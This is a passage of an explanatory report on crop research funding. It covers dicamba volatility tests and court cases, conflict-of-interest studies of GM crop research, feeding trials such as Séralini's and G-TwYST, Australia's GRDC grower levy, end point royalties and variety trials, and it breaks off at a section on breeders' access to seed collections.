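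University scientists accepted that some farmers had made mistakes but thought that vapour explained much of the damage. Droplets blown from a sprayer usually injure the nearest plants most, but the scientists saw hundred-acre fields injured evenly from end to end. To rule out spraying mistakes, Bob Scott of the University of Arkansas and his colleagues sprayed trays of soil with dicamba products far from any soybeans, then left the trays between rows of unsprayed soybeans under open-ended plastic covers for 48 hours. Dicamba evaporated from the soil and curled the leaves of the nearby plants.

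Monsanto's 88 percent figure does not rule out vapour damage, because dicamba can evaporate and harm other crops even when the person spraying it has also broken a rule. The figure also came from Monsanto's own investigation of cases in which it might have to pay.

Some of the scientists came under pressure. Monsanto asked Arkansas regulators to disregard Norsworthy's evidence because he had recommended a rival company's product. It also sued the regulators over a proposed ban on summer spraying. Its executives repeatedly called Bradley's supervisors at the University of Missouri. Partridge denied attacking Bradley and said the company respected his work.

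### What earlier tests could have shown

Scott's experiment needed only trays, soil and two days of exposure, so the universities could have run it in 2015 or 2016 if they had been allowed to test the product. It would have shown regulators that the new versions of dicamba could still evaporate and injure soybeans. Partridge's objection that meaningful data takes a long time applies to yield trials that run for seasons, but not to this test.

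But the trays stood beside the plants, under covers that would have held in some of the vapour. The experiment could not show how far vapour would travel from a sprayed field or how much of the 3.6 million acres it had damaged. Small plots also could not show what would happen when farmers sprayed millions of acres in the same few weeks of summer.

Arkansas is the best evidence that allowing universities to test was not enough to prevent damage. The state refused XtendiMax, which universities could not test for volatility, and accepted Engenia, which they could, but it still had some of the country's worst damage. Norsworthy's result was accurate, but it only compared Engenia with older products. He told Brownfield Ag News in *Universities denied volatility testing prior to launch* that Engenia's risk was "at least slightly lower", which does not mean it was low enough for widespread use.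 Some Arkansas farmers may also have misused Engenia or illegally sprayed XtendiMax and older dicamba. Reuters found no evidence that independent volatility tests of XtendiMax would have prevented the crisis. The tests would have given every state better information, though, and the EPA could have used it to set stricter limits before the first season.

### Courts and the current rules

The EPA has approved spraying dicamba over growing crops four times, and opponents have challenged every approval. National Agricultural Law Center (2026) describes how the cases went.

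| EPA approval | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The two-year approval expired before the court could rule |
| 2018 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it in June 2020 because the EPA had not shown that it would avoid unreasonable harm to the environment |
| 2020 | A federal court in Arizona overturned it in February 2024 because the EPA had not followed the required procedure |
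| 2026 | It expires on 6 February 2028, and environmental groups have challenged it in the Ninth Circuit |

The courts provided a check in place of the missing tests, but they were slow. By the first ruling against the EPA, in 2020, farmers had sprayed dicamba for three seasons and bought seed for a fourth. The ruling left them uncertain in the middle of summer about what they could spray.

In 2020 a jury awarded Bader Farms $15 million for its damaged orchards and $250 million in punitive damages against Monsanto. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $60 million. In 2022 the appeals court upheld the $15 million but ordered a new trial on the punitive damages. BASF was still facing that trial in April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *BASF Peach Orchard Pesticides Case Requires New Damages Trial* (2024).

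In its 2026 approval, the EPA halved the amount of dicamba a farmer may use each year, to one pound an acre, and doubled the required dose of an additive that reduces evaporation. It also banned spraying when the forecast is 95°F or hotter. EPA (2026) acknowledged that the ecological risks of drift and volatility "are real" but found no unreasonable risk if farmers follow the new label. The approval covers three products, including XtendiMax, renamed Stryax and now owned by Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018.

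The EPA had first proposed an approval without a fixed two-year limit. It settled on two seasons and promised to review incident reports and monitoring data before approving any more. The American Soybean Association (2026) has also gone to court over some of the conditions.

*Trump EPA Encouraged Dicamba-Maker Bayer to Recommend How Its Controversial, Drift-Prone Pesticide* (2026), by the Center for Biological Diversity, describes records suggesting that the company still had a large say in the rules. The Center, one of the groups suing the EPA over the approval, says that in 2025 the agency gave Bayer several options for limiting volatility and runoff, and that the final rules closely resembled the options Bayer chose.

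## Who paid for studies of genetically modified crops, and what they found

Monsanto stopped universities from testing how easily one weedkiller evaporated, and Pioneer prevented the publication of one set of lady beetle results. These cases do not show how much company money influenced the hundreds of other published studies of engineered crops. Several researchers have tried to measure this by sorting papers by who paid for them, where the authors worked and whether the results suited the companies. They found that scientists with company ties studied different questions and, in two of three comparisons, reported results more favourable to the companies, though it is much harder to show that the money changed the results.

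### Health and nutrition

Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, analysed 94 papers on the health effects or nutritional value of engineered crops. Two investigators classed each paper's conclusions as favourable to the crop's owner (for example, if it found no harm), unfavourable or neutral. A third investigator separately recorded the funders and the authors' employers.

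All 41 papers with at least one company author were favourable. Of the other papers, 39 were favourable, 12 were unfavourable and two were neutral. Excluding the neutral papers, 76 percent were favourable. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times.

Diels and colleagues found no such link for funding. Five of the six papers with company funding were favourable, compared with 29 of 37 without it, but six papers are too few to show much. More than half of the 94 papers did not declare any funding, including 34 of the 41 with company authors. The comparison left these papers out, though companies had presumably paid for many of them.

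The largest count covers 698 papers on the safety of engineered food and feed. Sanchez (2015), in *Conflict of interests and evidence base for GM crops*, found that 406 of them (58 percent) had no company authors or funding and 180 (26 percent) had one or both. Sanchez worked for ChileBio, an association that seed companies fund, and concluded that ties were too rare to be a serious problem. But the count does not show whether papers with ties reached different results. ISAAA's *Conflict of Interests and Evidence Base for GM Crops Safety Research* (2015) reports that under 5 percent of the papers had negative outcomes, without breaking this down by funder.

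Two years later, Sánchez and Parrott (2017), in *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects*, examined 35 papers that critics often cite as evidence of harm. They found funding or author ties in four, all to opponents of engineered crops. Greenpeace partly funded two of these, and an organic food entrepreneur helped fund another. Seventeen of the 35 gave no funding information. Sánchez and Parrott found methodological faults in all 35, such as diets that the researchers had not analysed for nutrients. But they did not apply the same checks to papers that found no harm, so it is unclear whether the papers that found no harm were any better.

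### Whether Bt crops work and keep working

*Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016) covers a subject on which companies' interests are easier to identify. The three researchers collected 672 papers on whether Bt crops control their target insects (efficacy) and whether that control lasts (durability). Two of them classified the papers from titles and abstracts, without seeing who wrote or funded them.

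The two researchers classified a finding as favourable if the crop controlled its pest or the pest remained susceptible. They classified poor control or growing resistance, such as Gassmann found in Iowa rootworms, as unfavourable, and theoretical models and new monitoring methods as neutral. They initially disagreed about a fifth of the outcomes and resolved the disagreements by discussion.

The review counted a paper as tied to a company if an author worked for one or if a company paid part of the cost. Of the 579 papers for which this could be determined, 229 (40 percent) had ties. Only 46 of all 672 papers included a conflict-of-interest declaration.

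| Topic | Papers with company ties | Favourable | Papers without ties | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 117 | 81 (69%) | 105 | 57 (54%) |
| Durability | 112 | 42 (38%) | 245 | 69 (28%) |
| Both | 229 | 123 (54%) | 350 | 126 (36%) |

Part of the 18-point gap in the bottom row comes from the choice of topic. Efficacy papers had favourable results more often than durability papers, with or without company ties, and they made up 51 percent of the papers with company ties but only 30 percent of the others. Among papers with company ties, 69 percent of those on efficacy and 38 percent of those on durability had favourable results. If these papers had covered the two topics in the same proportions as the others, with the same success rate on each, 47 percent would have been favourable instead of 54. Topic therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 points, leaving 11. Guillemaud and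 colleagues used a slightly different calculation and also found that topic explained the smaller part.

This is good evidence that company involvement was associated with different research questions. Companies had more reason to study whether a crop worked than how soon insects would overcome it. Other scientists seem to have valued research on durability more, since they cited it more often than research on efficacy, after adjusting for the papers' age and number of authors.

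The remaining 11 points have several possible explanations. Companies may have kept unfavourable results out of print, studied better crops or used different methods. The result may also have affected whether a paper showed a company tie, since a company might prefer that authors not mention its support for a paper with a bad result, and academics might be more willing to invite company scientists to join a paper with a good one. Guillemaud and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also counted only employment and declared funding, so a consultant or patent holder at a university could appear to have no ties.

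### How honest studies can produce the same pattern

Suppose a company develops 100 Bt varieties, of which 60 control the pest well and 40 do not. It tests them privately, drops 30 of the 40 poor ones and pays university scientists to write a paper on each of the remaining 70. Of those papers, 60, or 86 percent, are favourable. If other scientists tested all 100 varieties with public money, only 60 percent of their papers would be favourable. Every paper is accurate, and the gap comes entirely from the company's screening.

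Suppose instead that the company pays scientists to test all 100 varieties and blocks publication of 30 of the 40 bad results. Journals again contain 70 company-funded papers, 60 of them favourable. Sorting the papers by funder and outcome therefore can't show whether the company dropped poor products, as in the first case, or hid failures, as in the second.

Public scientists can also choose what they study. Gassmann collected rootworms from fields where farmers had complained of damage, and those fields were likely to give worse results than fields chosen at random.

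The best way to distinguish screening from suppression is to know which studies scientists started as well as which they published. Medical researchers commonly register trials in advance, but ecologists do not. Nobody can therefore know what share of field studies goes unpublished, as Meissle, Naranjo and Romeis (2022) point out in *Does the growing of Bt maize change abundance or ecological function*.

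Their review improves on the earlier comparisons by using each study's measurements instead of its authors' conclusions. It combines field data from 120 articles on whether Bt corn reduces the numbers of insects, spiders and other animals it is not meant to kill. In studies with company authors or funding, these animals were somewhat less common in Bt corn than in ordinary corn. Studies without company ties showed no difference between the two.

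This is the opposite of what company bias would produce, but the evidence is weak. Two articles supplied 477 of the 874 company-tied records, and one of them included many counts of a wasp that lays its eggs in corn borers. Bt corn kills corn borers, so it should also reduce the number of these wasps. Still, the result shows a risk in Diels and colleagues' advice that regulators prefer studies without company ties, because leaving out the company-tied studies here would have made Bt corn look better.

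### The Séralini dispute

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, and colleagues published a two-year study of rats that ate Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant corn, NK603, or drank water containing the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths than in untreated rats. The journal retracted the paper the next year, and Séralini's group republished it elsewhere in 2014.

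Each side accused the other of hidden interests. Séralini's group wrote in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* (2014) that several of its critics held patents on engineered crops, and that Monsanto employees had at first declared no conflicts of interest. Sánchez and Parrott later traced funding for Séralini's work to a foundation that supported campaigns against such crops.

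The study had a serious problem whoever paid for it. It compared nine treated groups of ten female rats with a single control group of ten, and used a strain that often develops mammary tumours without treatment. In a later trial with a different strain, 44 percent of untreated females developed them. At that rate, a group of ten would have four or five rats with tumours on average, but about one group in 11 would have seven or more by chance. With nine groups, the chance that at least one would reach seven is more than half. The trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of Séralini's results, though this does not prove that chance was the cause.

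### Public feeding trials

When Séralini's paper appeared, the European Union was already funding the GRACE project to test whether feeding trials help regulators judge engineered crops. *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences* describes five GRACE trials with groups of 10 to 20 rats of each sex. The European Commission chose the crop, a Bt corn called MON810, and the rats ate diets containing 11 or 33 percent of it. The project found no harm after 90 days (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014, *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties*) or after a year (*One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety*).

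The Commission then funded G-TwYST, a four-year project that began in 2014, partly to address the concerns Séralini had raised. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) report two 90-day trials and one two-year trial of NK603 in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*. The two-year trial had five diets: ordinary corn, and NK603 at 11 or 33 percent, with or without Roundup sprayed in the field. The researchers fed each diet to 70 male and 70 female rats, 700 in all, and killed 20 of each 70 for examination after a year. They grew the corn in Canada and flew nearly 16 tonnes of it to Germany.

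G-TwYST published its plans before the trials began and asked outsiders to comment on them. It invited more than 700 people to each consultation. Seventy people from industry, campaign groups, regulators and research took part in at least one, and the researchers answered all 158 written comments publicly. Because of the first workshop, they added tests of hormone levels and a trial with 50 percent corn in the diet. Critics could read the draft results if they signed a confidentiality agreement, and anyone can now download the raw data.

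Staff who fed and dissected the rats did not know which diet each animal had eaten, but the pathologist who examined the tissues did. The researchers argued that knowing the diet makes subtle damage easier to spot and keeps the results comparable with older studies. However, the pathologist's expectations could have influenced the findings.

The researchers concluded that NK603 caused no harm, although significantly more males died on the diet with the most Roundup-treated corn than on ordinary corn. Of the 50 males kept on that diet for two years, 17 died of pituitary tumours, compared with 12 of 50 controls. But pituitary tumours were no more common overall in that group (58 percent, against 62 percent of controls). The researchers attributed the deaths to weight, because these males became much heavier in the second year and heavy rats tend to develop tumours earlier.

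Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers tested four diets in each sex for higher mortality. If those eight tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

The trials also had limited power to detect small effects. Toxicologists testing a single chemical can give rats many times the dose people receive, but they cannot do this with corn without unbalancing the diet. At the project's final conference, some participants objected that the corn should have had much more Roundup on it. The researchers replied that this would not have been normal farming practice and that testing glyphosate itself was outside the project's remit.

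France ran its own public programme, GMO90+, in which researchers fed rats MON810 or NK603 for six months and looked for early signs of harm in their blood, urine and organs. They found no biologically meaningful effects.

### What the trials changed

The trials did not persuade organised critics. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, wrote after GRACE's final conference that "a relatively small number of biased experts" had come to dominate the EU's research on engineered plants. It said the results fitted industry's expectations, including the view that compulsory feeding trials were unnecessary. Public funding did not address Testbiotech's objection to who had designed and interpreted the research. The group's reaction is poor evidence of wider public opinion.

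European law still required a 90-day rat trial in 2024. In that year's *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP910521*, the European Food Safety Authority's expert panel considered the trial unnecessary for a new corn, but the company had supplied one to comply with the law. The panel's 2021 *Assessment of genetically modified maize 1507 × MIR162 × MON810 × NK603* notes evidence from the G-TwYST project that rats can tolerate a diet of 50 percent corn, but calls for further confirmation.

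### Who paid and who controlled

A study's independence depends on who controls its question, method and publication, not just on who pays for it. The Commission chose the corn for both European projects and required G-TwYST to follow the food safety authority's protocols, but the trials still count as independent testing because the makers of the corn had no such control. Monsanto funded some of Gassmann's work, and the researchers still published evidence that its corn was failing. But Pioneer's lady beetle contracts gave the company a veto over publication.

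Guillemaud and colleagues proposed a way for companies to pay for research without controlling it. Companies, governments and campaign groups would contribute to a common fund. An independent agency would invite research proposals, and a committee of scientists with as few conflicts of interest as possible would choose among them. Researchers would not deal directly with the companies, and their next grant would not depend on whether their last result had pleased a sponsor.

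The fund would still need someone to appoint the committee, and Testbiotech's complaint suggests that people would fight over those appointments. It would also need contributions that companies could not withdraw after a bad result. If contributions were voluntary, each company could save money by leaving the others to pay.

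## Farmer levies that pay for breeding research and variety trials

Each company could have left the others to pay into the common fund that Guillemaud and colleagues proposed. Farmers face the same temptation with research that would help all of them, so several countries fund it through a compulsory levy on crop sales. Australia has one of the most developed systems. Its grain growers' levy pays for germplasm improvement, advice to farmers and national trials that compare rival companies' varieties.

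### Why farmers rarely share the cost voluntarily

Suppose 400 farms in one Australian district each harvest 2,000 tonnes of wheat from 1,000 hectares and sell it for A$350 a tonne. Local trials costing A$500,000 would show that a new variety yields 5 percent more than the one everyone grows. Steve Jefferies, a former managing director of Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC), values that advantage at A$35 a hectare, before the cost of seed, in GRDC's *NVT independent and data rich*. If each farm sows 200 hectares of the new variety the next season, it gains A$7,000, and the district gains A$2.8 million.

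A farm that paid for the trials alone would lose $493,000. If all 400 farms split the cost equally, each would pay $1,250 and get $7,000 in benefits. But a farm that doesn't pay can still read the results. If one farm refused to pay, the trials would shrink by 1/400, and if their value shrank in proportion, that farm would lose about $18 in benefits and keep its $1,250. Every farm has the same incentive not to pay, so the trials may never take place, even though they would be worth more than five times their cost.

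A law requiring every farm to pay 0.18 percent of its wheat sales would raise the $500,000 and leave each farm $5,750 better off. Larger farms would pay more, but they also have more land on which to use the results.

Grain Trade Australia's *Grain Levies* (2018) describes a voluntary levy in Western Australia that funds research through a growers' council. Farmers who contribute pay 0.5 percent of their net returns, about half the rate of the compulsory national levy.

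### How the Australian corporation works

Australian farmers were paying research levies into trust funds by the 1950s, and the national government added matching money. *Grain Research Funding in Australia* (Gray and Bolek, 2012) describes how a 1989 Act replaced this arrangement with research corporations for individual industries. The Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC), which covers 25 grain crops, dates from 1990. It pays universities, state governments, companies and growers' groups to do research and does none itself.

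Australian grain growers pay the Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC) 0.99 percent of the farm-gate value of their crop, and another 0.03 percent goes to biosecurity and residue testing. The national government matches the research levy up to 0.5 percent of the harvest's three-year average value (Alsop 2025, *Keep levies, boost R&D spend*). A farm that sells $700,000 of wheat pays $6,930 for research, and the government adds up to about $3,500.

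The grain buyer usually deducts the levy and passes it to the government. A farmer who sells directly to the end user, or uses the grain in another business such as feeding cattle for sale, has to work out the amount and pay it.

The government's 2026–27 budget forecast that the GRDC would receive $216.1 million from growers and $125 million from the government, so growers would supply about 63 percent of the combined total. *Budget shows GRDC cash reserves tipped to rise to $836.4M* (Alsop, 2026) reports planned research spending of $315 million. In 2011–12 the GRDC spent $150.2 million on more than 1,200 projects, according to its report for that year.

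The agriculture minister, rather than growers, appoints the directors who spend this money. A selection committee puts forward the candidates. According to the Australian Government's *Grains Research and Development Corporation Selection Committee*, the committee's presiding member consults growers' organisations when nominating its other members. The 1989 Act requires a board chosen for its skills, a five-year plan, an annual operating plan and public reports. Growers' influence therefore comes mainly from consultation over the plan and from their organisations' access to the minister.

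### Royalties on harvested grain

A levy suits research that anyone can use, but a breeder can charge for a finished variety if the law allows it. Australia's first plant variety law, in 1987, gave breeders rights only over the seed they sold, which earned them little because most farmers sowed saved seed. A 1994 law extended the rights to the harvest. Farmers may still save seed, but for 20 years they owe the breeder a payment, called an end point royalty, whenever they sell a crop of the variety.

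The breeder sets the royalty for each variety when releasing it. *Plant breeder's rights*, from South Australia's farming department, PIRSA, puts the usual rate at $3 to $5 a tonne, with popular varieties reaching $10. At $350 a tonne, the usual rate is about 1 percent of the grain's value. Some grain buyers deduct the royalty and earn a fee for doing so. In *Support breeding innovation by complying with EPR requirements*, Grain Trade Australia asks buyers who don't deduct it to send sales records to the breeders' collectors, who then invoice the farmer.

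Unlike a high seed price, a royalty per tonne also shares risk between farmer and breeder. The royalty rises with the size of the harvest, so a farmer whose crop fails in a drought owes almost nothing. The breeder earns more from a variety that yields well for many years.

Royalties took more than a decade to raise much money. Gray and Bolek identify three obstacles. The industry had to agree on standard contracts and a way to collect the money. New varieties had to be good enough to compete with older ones that carried no royalty. Some public breeders were also reluctant to charge royalties, which limited what other breeders could charge. By 2012, 18 years after the law that made them possible, royalties covered the wheat companies' breeding costs.

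### Breeding companies with public shareholders

Royalties let the GRDC stop paying directly for wheat breeding. In the early 1990s Australia had nine wheat programmes, all at universities or state farming departments. In 1999 the GRDC decided to replace them with three companies in which it would hold shares. A fourth company, LongReach, started as a private venture. Gray and Bolek list the four companies' owners and staff as of about 2012.

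| Company | Founded | Main owners | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Grain Technologies (AGT) | 2002 | GRDC, a South Australian state institute, the University of Adelaide, the French seed group Limagrain | 48 |
| InterGrain | 2007 | Western Australian government, GRDC, Monsanto | 30 |
| LongReach | 2002 | Pacific Seeds, Syngenta | 10 |
| HRZ Wheats | 2003 | CSIRO (Australia's national science agency), a New Zealand public institute, GRDC, the farm supplier Landmark, Dow | 5 |

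Britain sold its wheat breeders outright, but Australian public bodies kept shares in theirs and brought in multinational companies as minority investors. The GRDC moved its money toward germplasm improvement, crop management and small crops that attracted few companies. It required institutions it funded for germplasm improvement to make their results available to all breeders.

Gray and Bolek, agricultural economists at the University of Saskatchewan in Canada, still worried about market power. A variety costs the same to breed however many farmers plant it. If it costs $5 million and farmers harvest a million tonnes of it, the breeder needs $5 a tonne to recover the cost. If they harvest 5 million tonnes, $1 a tonne is enough. Large breeders therefore have an advantage, and the industry may shrink to one or two firms that can raise prices. Royalties were already rising in 2012, when those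 on the newest wheats were about $3 a tonne or more. PIRSA's later range of $3 to $5 suggests they kept rising, though not dramatically.

Farmers can pay much more for breeding through seed sales than through levies and royalties. Gray and Bolek estimated that American corn growers spent 10 percent of their gross crop income on seed in 2010, while companies spent the equivalent of about 1 percent of that income on corn research. An Australian wheat grower spends about 2 percent of the crop's value on the research levy and a $4 royalty. The comparison is rough, because the price of corn seed also covers producing the hybrid seed and traits that save farmers money on pest control. But most of the levy goes to research, while seed revenue also has to cover production, marketing and profit.

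### Western Canada without harvest royalties

Western Canadian wheat farmers also pay a levy that supports breeding, mainly in federal government and university programmes. Canadian wheat breeders had no end point royalties in 2012. Gray and Bolek put total spending on wheat breeding at about $20 million a year, mostly public. Canola, an oilseed crop of similar value to farmers, received about $65 million in private research funding and $20 million in public funding.

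Canola companies could fund research because hybrids and patented traits meant farmers had to keep buying seed. Canola growers spent 15 percent of their gross income on seed, a larger share than American corn growers spent. Canadian wheat farmers avoided that cost but got much less research.

By 2019 Canadians were debating whether to adopt royalties like Australia's. In Seed World's *Value Creation* (2019), Jason Reinheimer, an Australian wheat breeder working for Limagrain in Canada, recalled having the same arguments years earlier with his father, a farmer. He said the royalties were not popular in Australia at first.

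Royalties reward finished varieties rather than the earlier steps, so they would not replace everything the Canadian stations do. Farmers can use a levy to pay for an extra breeder or a larger trial at a federal site, but the government owns the site, employs the scientists and decides whether it stays open. Australian growers are less exposed to any one closure because the GRDC can move its contracts to another institution, if one still has the staff and fields to do the work.

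### Trials that compare every company's varieties

Once companies were breeding wheat, growers needed independent comparisons of the varieties. GRDC's *NVT a world leader in independent variety evaluation* gives this as one reason for starting the National Variety Trials in 2005. State farming departments had previously run their own comparisons, each with its own methods. The GRDC replaced these with trials that all follow the same methods, and now pays contractors to run more than 640 a year at over 300 places, covering ten crops. It audits the trials and publishes the yield, grain quality and disease resistance of varieties on sale.

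This testing is independent because no breeder controls the method or approves publication. In Minnesota, Ostlie's comparison of rootworm corn ended when one company withdrew its permission. In Australia, GRDC reports that 74 percent of growers use the trial data to choose varieties, so a company that kept its wheat out of the trials would probably lose sales.

The trials have two weaknesses. Breeders decide which unreleased varieties to enter, so a poor variety that a company drops early may never appear in the results. Also, in 2012 Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation part-owned three of the four wheat companies whose varieties it was comparing. Common methods and published results make it harder to favour one company, but an organisation without shares in any breeder would have been a more convincing judge.

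Until recently the GRDC also paid to test companies' varieties that were not yet on sale. Companies now pay to enter these varieties and can enter as many as they like. GRDC's *NVT changes to yield results for growers* explains that the organisers wanted to lift the limits on company entries and keep the programme sustainable. It is sensible for companies to pay, because early results help them decide what to sell. Paying doesn't give them control over the results, although the programme may come to depend on their fees.

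Britain's Recommended List gives growers trial figures, as the Australian trials do, but its organisers also decide which varieties to recommend. Wheat varieties have rarely sold well without a place on the list, so companies have a strong commercial reason to submit their seed, and the testers need no special contract to get it.

### What the money has achieved

The GRDC says the variety trials have led farmers to adopt better varieties faster. When the trials began, a new variety took an average of ten years to reach its largest planted area, and managing director Nigel Hart says the trials have cut that by two or three years. Companies' marketing may explain some of the change. In its 2011–12 report, the GRDC put the trials' benefit-cost ratio at only 1.2, meaning each dollar spent returned $1.20, compared with a ratio of 7.2 for research scholarships.

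The low figure for the trials does not necessarily mean they failed. Farmers would eventually have found good varieties through state trials, neighbours or their own fields, so an evaluation should count only the benefit of finding them sooner. The 400-farm example assumes that farmers would have learned nothing without the trials, so its return of more than five to one is an upper limit for such a case.

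Research projects have had higher ratios. ACIL Allen's *Right-sizing GRDC RD&E investment* (2025), a review GRDC commissioned from an economics consultancy, found a median ratio of 6.43 across 32 selected projects. A few very high results raised the average to 9.32. GRDC's *The NGN delivers large gains to growers* reports an average of 8.4 for 54 regional projects, with individual results in the sample ranging from 0 (no return) to 34.

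All these numbers are somewhat uncertain because ACIL Allen did not check the information it got from the GRDC, and the 32 projects may not be typical. The regional figures also include guesses about how many farmers will adopt the results. Still, the projects as a group would have lost money only if the ratios were far too high.

National yields also suggest that the levy helps, but they don't show how much, because nobody can observe what yields would have been without it. ACIL Allen found that higher yields explain most of the growth in Australian grain production over 30 years, despite severe droughts. It also ranked Australia first for public grain research as a share of the value of the crop, and attributed this mainly to stable funding. Over the same period, though, farmers improved their methods, and some of the new techniques came from abroad or from companies.

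### Whether growers choose short-term research

Farmers who pay for research out of each harvest may want results they can use by the next one. ACIL Allen found that only 8 percent of the GRDC's investment between 2010 and 2024 went to strategic research, its term for work that seeks new knowledge without a specific use in view. Applied research took 30 percent, development 36 percent, helping farmers adopt results 19 percent and commercialisation 7 percent. Across wealthy countries, basic research makes up about 22 percent of all research spending and 32 percent of research spending in government bodies.

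The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GRDC because other Australian bodies also fund basic science. In 2012 Gray and Bolek put the GRDC's share of the country's grain research spending at about 30 percent, so growers might reasonably concentrate on work that helps them and leave the rest to universities and taxpayers. But the national government's own farm research has fallen by an average of 3.0 percent a year since 2005–06, and the state governments' by 1.9 percent, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Agricultural research and development investment in Australia*. Total public funding still grew by 1.4 percent a year after inflation, so much of the work may have moved to universities.

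The levy may have encouraged governments to withdraw funding, as Lord Carter complained of the British Treasury in 1987, though Gray and Bolek thought the Australian states might have cut their spending anyway. In July 2025 the GRDC announced an extra $60 million a year for strategic research, training and other research capacity. This responds to the objection, but strategic research will take years to produce results.

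Environmental research is harder to fund through grower levies because the people who benefit may not grow grain. The GRDC must link the benefits of this research to growers, directly or indirectly. Growers have good reason to pay for research that saves their own soil, but less reason to pay for studies of pollution that reaches someone else's river. They may also oppose research that could lead to restrictions. American soybean growers have gone to court over some limits on the herbicide dicamba.

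The usual way to make levy-funded research serve more than growers' interests is for the government to contribute. ODI's *Public plant breeding in an era of privatisation* (2000), by Robert Tripp and Derek Byerlee, argues that levies work best when farmers control the funding and the agenda, and governments add matching grants to promote consumer and environmental interests. Australia follows this only in part, since the government's money goes into the same fund as the growers'. Hart says the GRDC has expanded its work on climate and on keeping out foreign pests because the government cares about both. Pests also threaten growers, so this is not much evidence that the GRDC would fund research that costs growers money.

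### Droughts and reserves

A levy on the value of grain raises less money when harvests or prices are poor, but many research projects need steady funding for several years. The government's contribution fell to $53.4 million in 2019–20, then rose to $138.3 million by 2023–24, after much larger harvests.

The three-year average softens these swings in the government's share but not in the growers'. If harvests are worth a steady $20 billion a year and one falls by 30 percent, levy income drops from $198 million to about $139 million that year. The most the government will add drops only from $100 million to $90 million, although the bad harvest stays in the average for two more years.

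The GRDC protects its projects with a reserve, which reached $728.5 million in 2024–25. The usual target for the reserve is 45 percent of the next year's expenses. ACIL Allen modelled a severe drought that would reduce the GRDC's income by $772.7 million over ten years. Even if the GRDC did not cut spending, the reserve would stay above its target until 2030–31, which would give the board time to adjust.

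But growers and ministers can see a large reserve as money the GRDC does not need. In 2025 Grain Producers Australia, one of two grower organisations the government consults, proposed cutting the research levy from 0.99 to 0.79 percent and raising the biosecurity charge. Grain Central's *GPA survey response shows 75pc want cut in R&D levy* (2025) reports that three-quarters of respondents agreed. Seventy-six percent had not known about the reserve, and 72 percent did not know how much they paid each year.

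The cut would have lowered growers' payments to the GRDC by a fifth, or about $44 million a year at the 2026–27 forecast. Under the published formula, the government's contribution would not have fallen, because growers would still have paid more than the 0.5 percent that it matches. This made the cut more attractive.

In February 2026 the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, rejected the proposal because it lacked "clear and compelling support". *Ag Minister rejects GPA levy proposal* (Alsop, 2026) reports that about 2 percent of levy payers, or roughly 400 of 19,400, had taken part. The other recognised organisation, GrainGrowers, had not backed the change. Such a small response is weak evidence of what most growers want, and it does not show that they actively support the current rate.

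By June 2025 the GRDC had already committed $525 million to future projects, so less of the reserve is idle than it seems. ACIL Allen advised spending more on research because it expected a much higher return from research than from investing the reserve. This expectation depends on new projects being about as good as the old ones. The review also warned that a significant cut in the levy could reduce research in the long run, yet it scored a cut as having no effect on research outcomes. The GRDC now plans to run deficits until at least 2029–30 and cover them from the reserve.

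Government support is not certain either. A former GRDC chair told Alsop it was surprising that ministers had not tried to reduce their contribution, given the size of the reserve. Hart was confident that the contribution was safe.

In Britain, the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board collects the levy that pays for the Recommended List. Its 2024/25 annual report describes a regular vote and a process for levy ballots. In 2021 potato and horticultural growers voted to end their levies, and ministers agreed. Cereal growers still pay theirs. A ballot gives a levy body a strong reason to show growers what they get for their money, but it can also end research before its benefits arrive.

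### What a levy needs

The Australian levy works because the law identifies who must pay, and those growers are also the main users of the research. The levy covers named crops, and the government has a record of the growers who sell them. A charge on all food shoppers would reach more of the people who benefit, but shoppers would have little reason to monitor the spending.

Governments can practically collect a levy when farmers sell their crop, because a few grain buyers can deduct it from their payments to thousands of farms, and each sale already has a price and a weight. Tripp and Byerlee point out that levies work only for crops that farmers sell, so levies cannot pay for research on food that poor families grow for themselves.

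Making a levy compulsory stops farms from leaving others to pay, and Tripp and Byerlee found that this usually takes legislation. Some farmers will pay without compulsion, as they did under Western Australia's voluntary levy, but the 1989 Act gave Australia's growers a fund large enough for national trials. The law must also give the government some reason to keep the levy when payers object, as Collins kept it when a small group asked for a cut.

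To collect royalties, breeders also needed the 1994 law, and buyers had to know which variety was in each load. Without royalties, the GRDC would have had to keep spending part of the levy on finished wheat varieties, leaving less for germplasm improvement and for crops too small to support a breeding company.

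## Seed collections and rules that keep breeding material available

A levy can pay a breeder's salary, but the breeder also needs plants to cross. Companies own most of the best corn and soybean lines, and a public breeder who cannot use them has to start from weaker parents. Breeders have kept some access to breeding material through the six arrangements below.

| Arrangement | What breeders can get | Who can use it | When | Terms |
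|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research exemption in US plant variety law | Any protected variety they can obtain | Anyone | From the first sale | Free to breed from, but the owner need not supply seed |
| Expiry of protection | Companies' corn lines | Anyone | After about 20 years | Free from the USDA if no patent still applies |
| Public gene banks | Farmers' old varieties, wild relatives and public lines | Breeders and researchers | On request | Free or nearly free |
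| Germplasm Enhancement of Maize project | Crosses between exotic corn and company lines | Members first, then everyone | As the work proceeds | Members contribute breeding and field trials |
| International seed treaty | Seed of listed food and forage crops | Breeders who sign its contract | On request | Payment on some later sales |
| Open Source Seed Initiative | Varieties that breeders choose to pledge | Anyone | On release | Nobody may restrict the seed or its descendants |

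### Permission to breed from a protected variety

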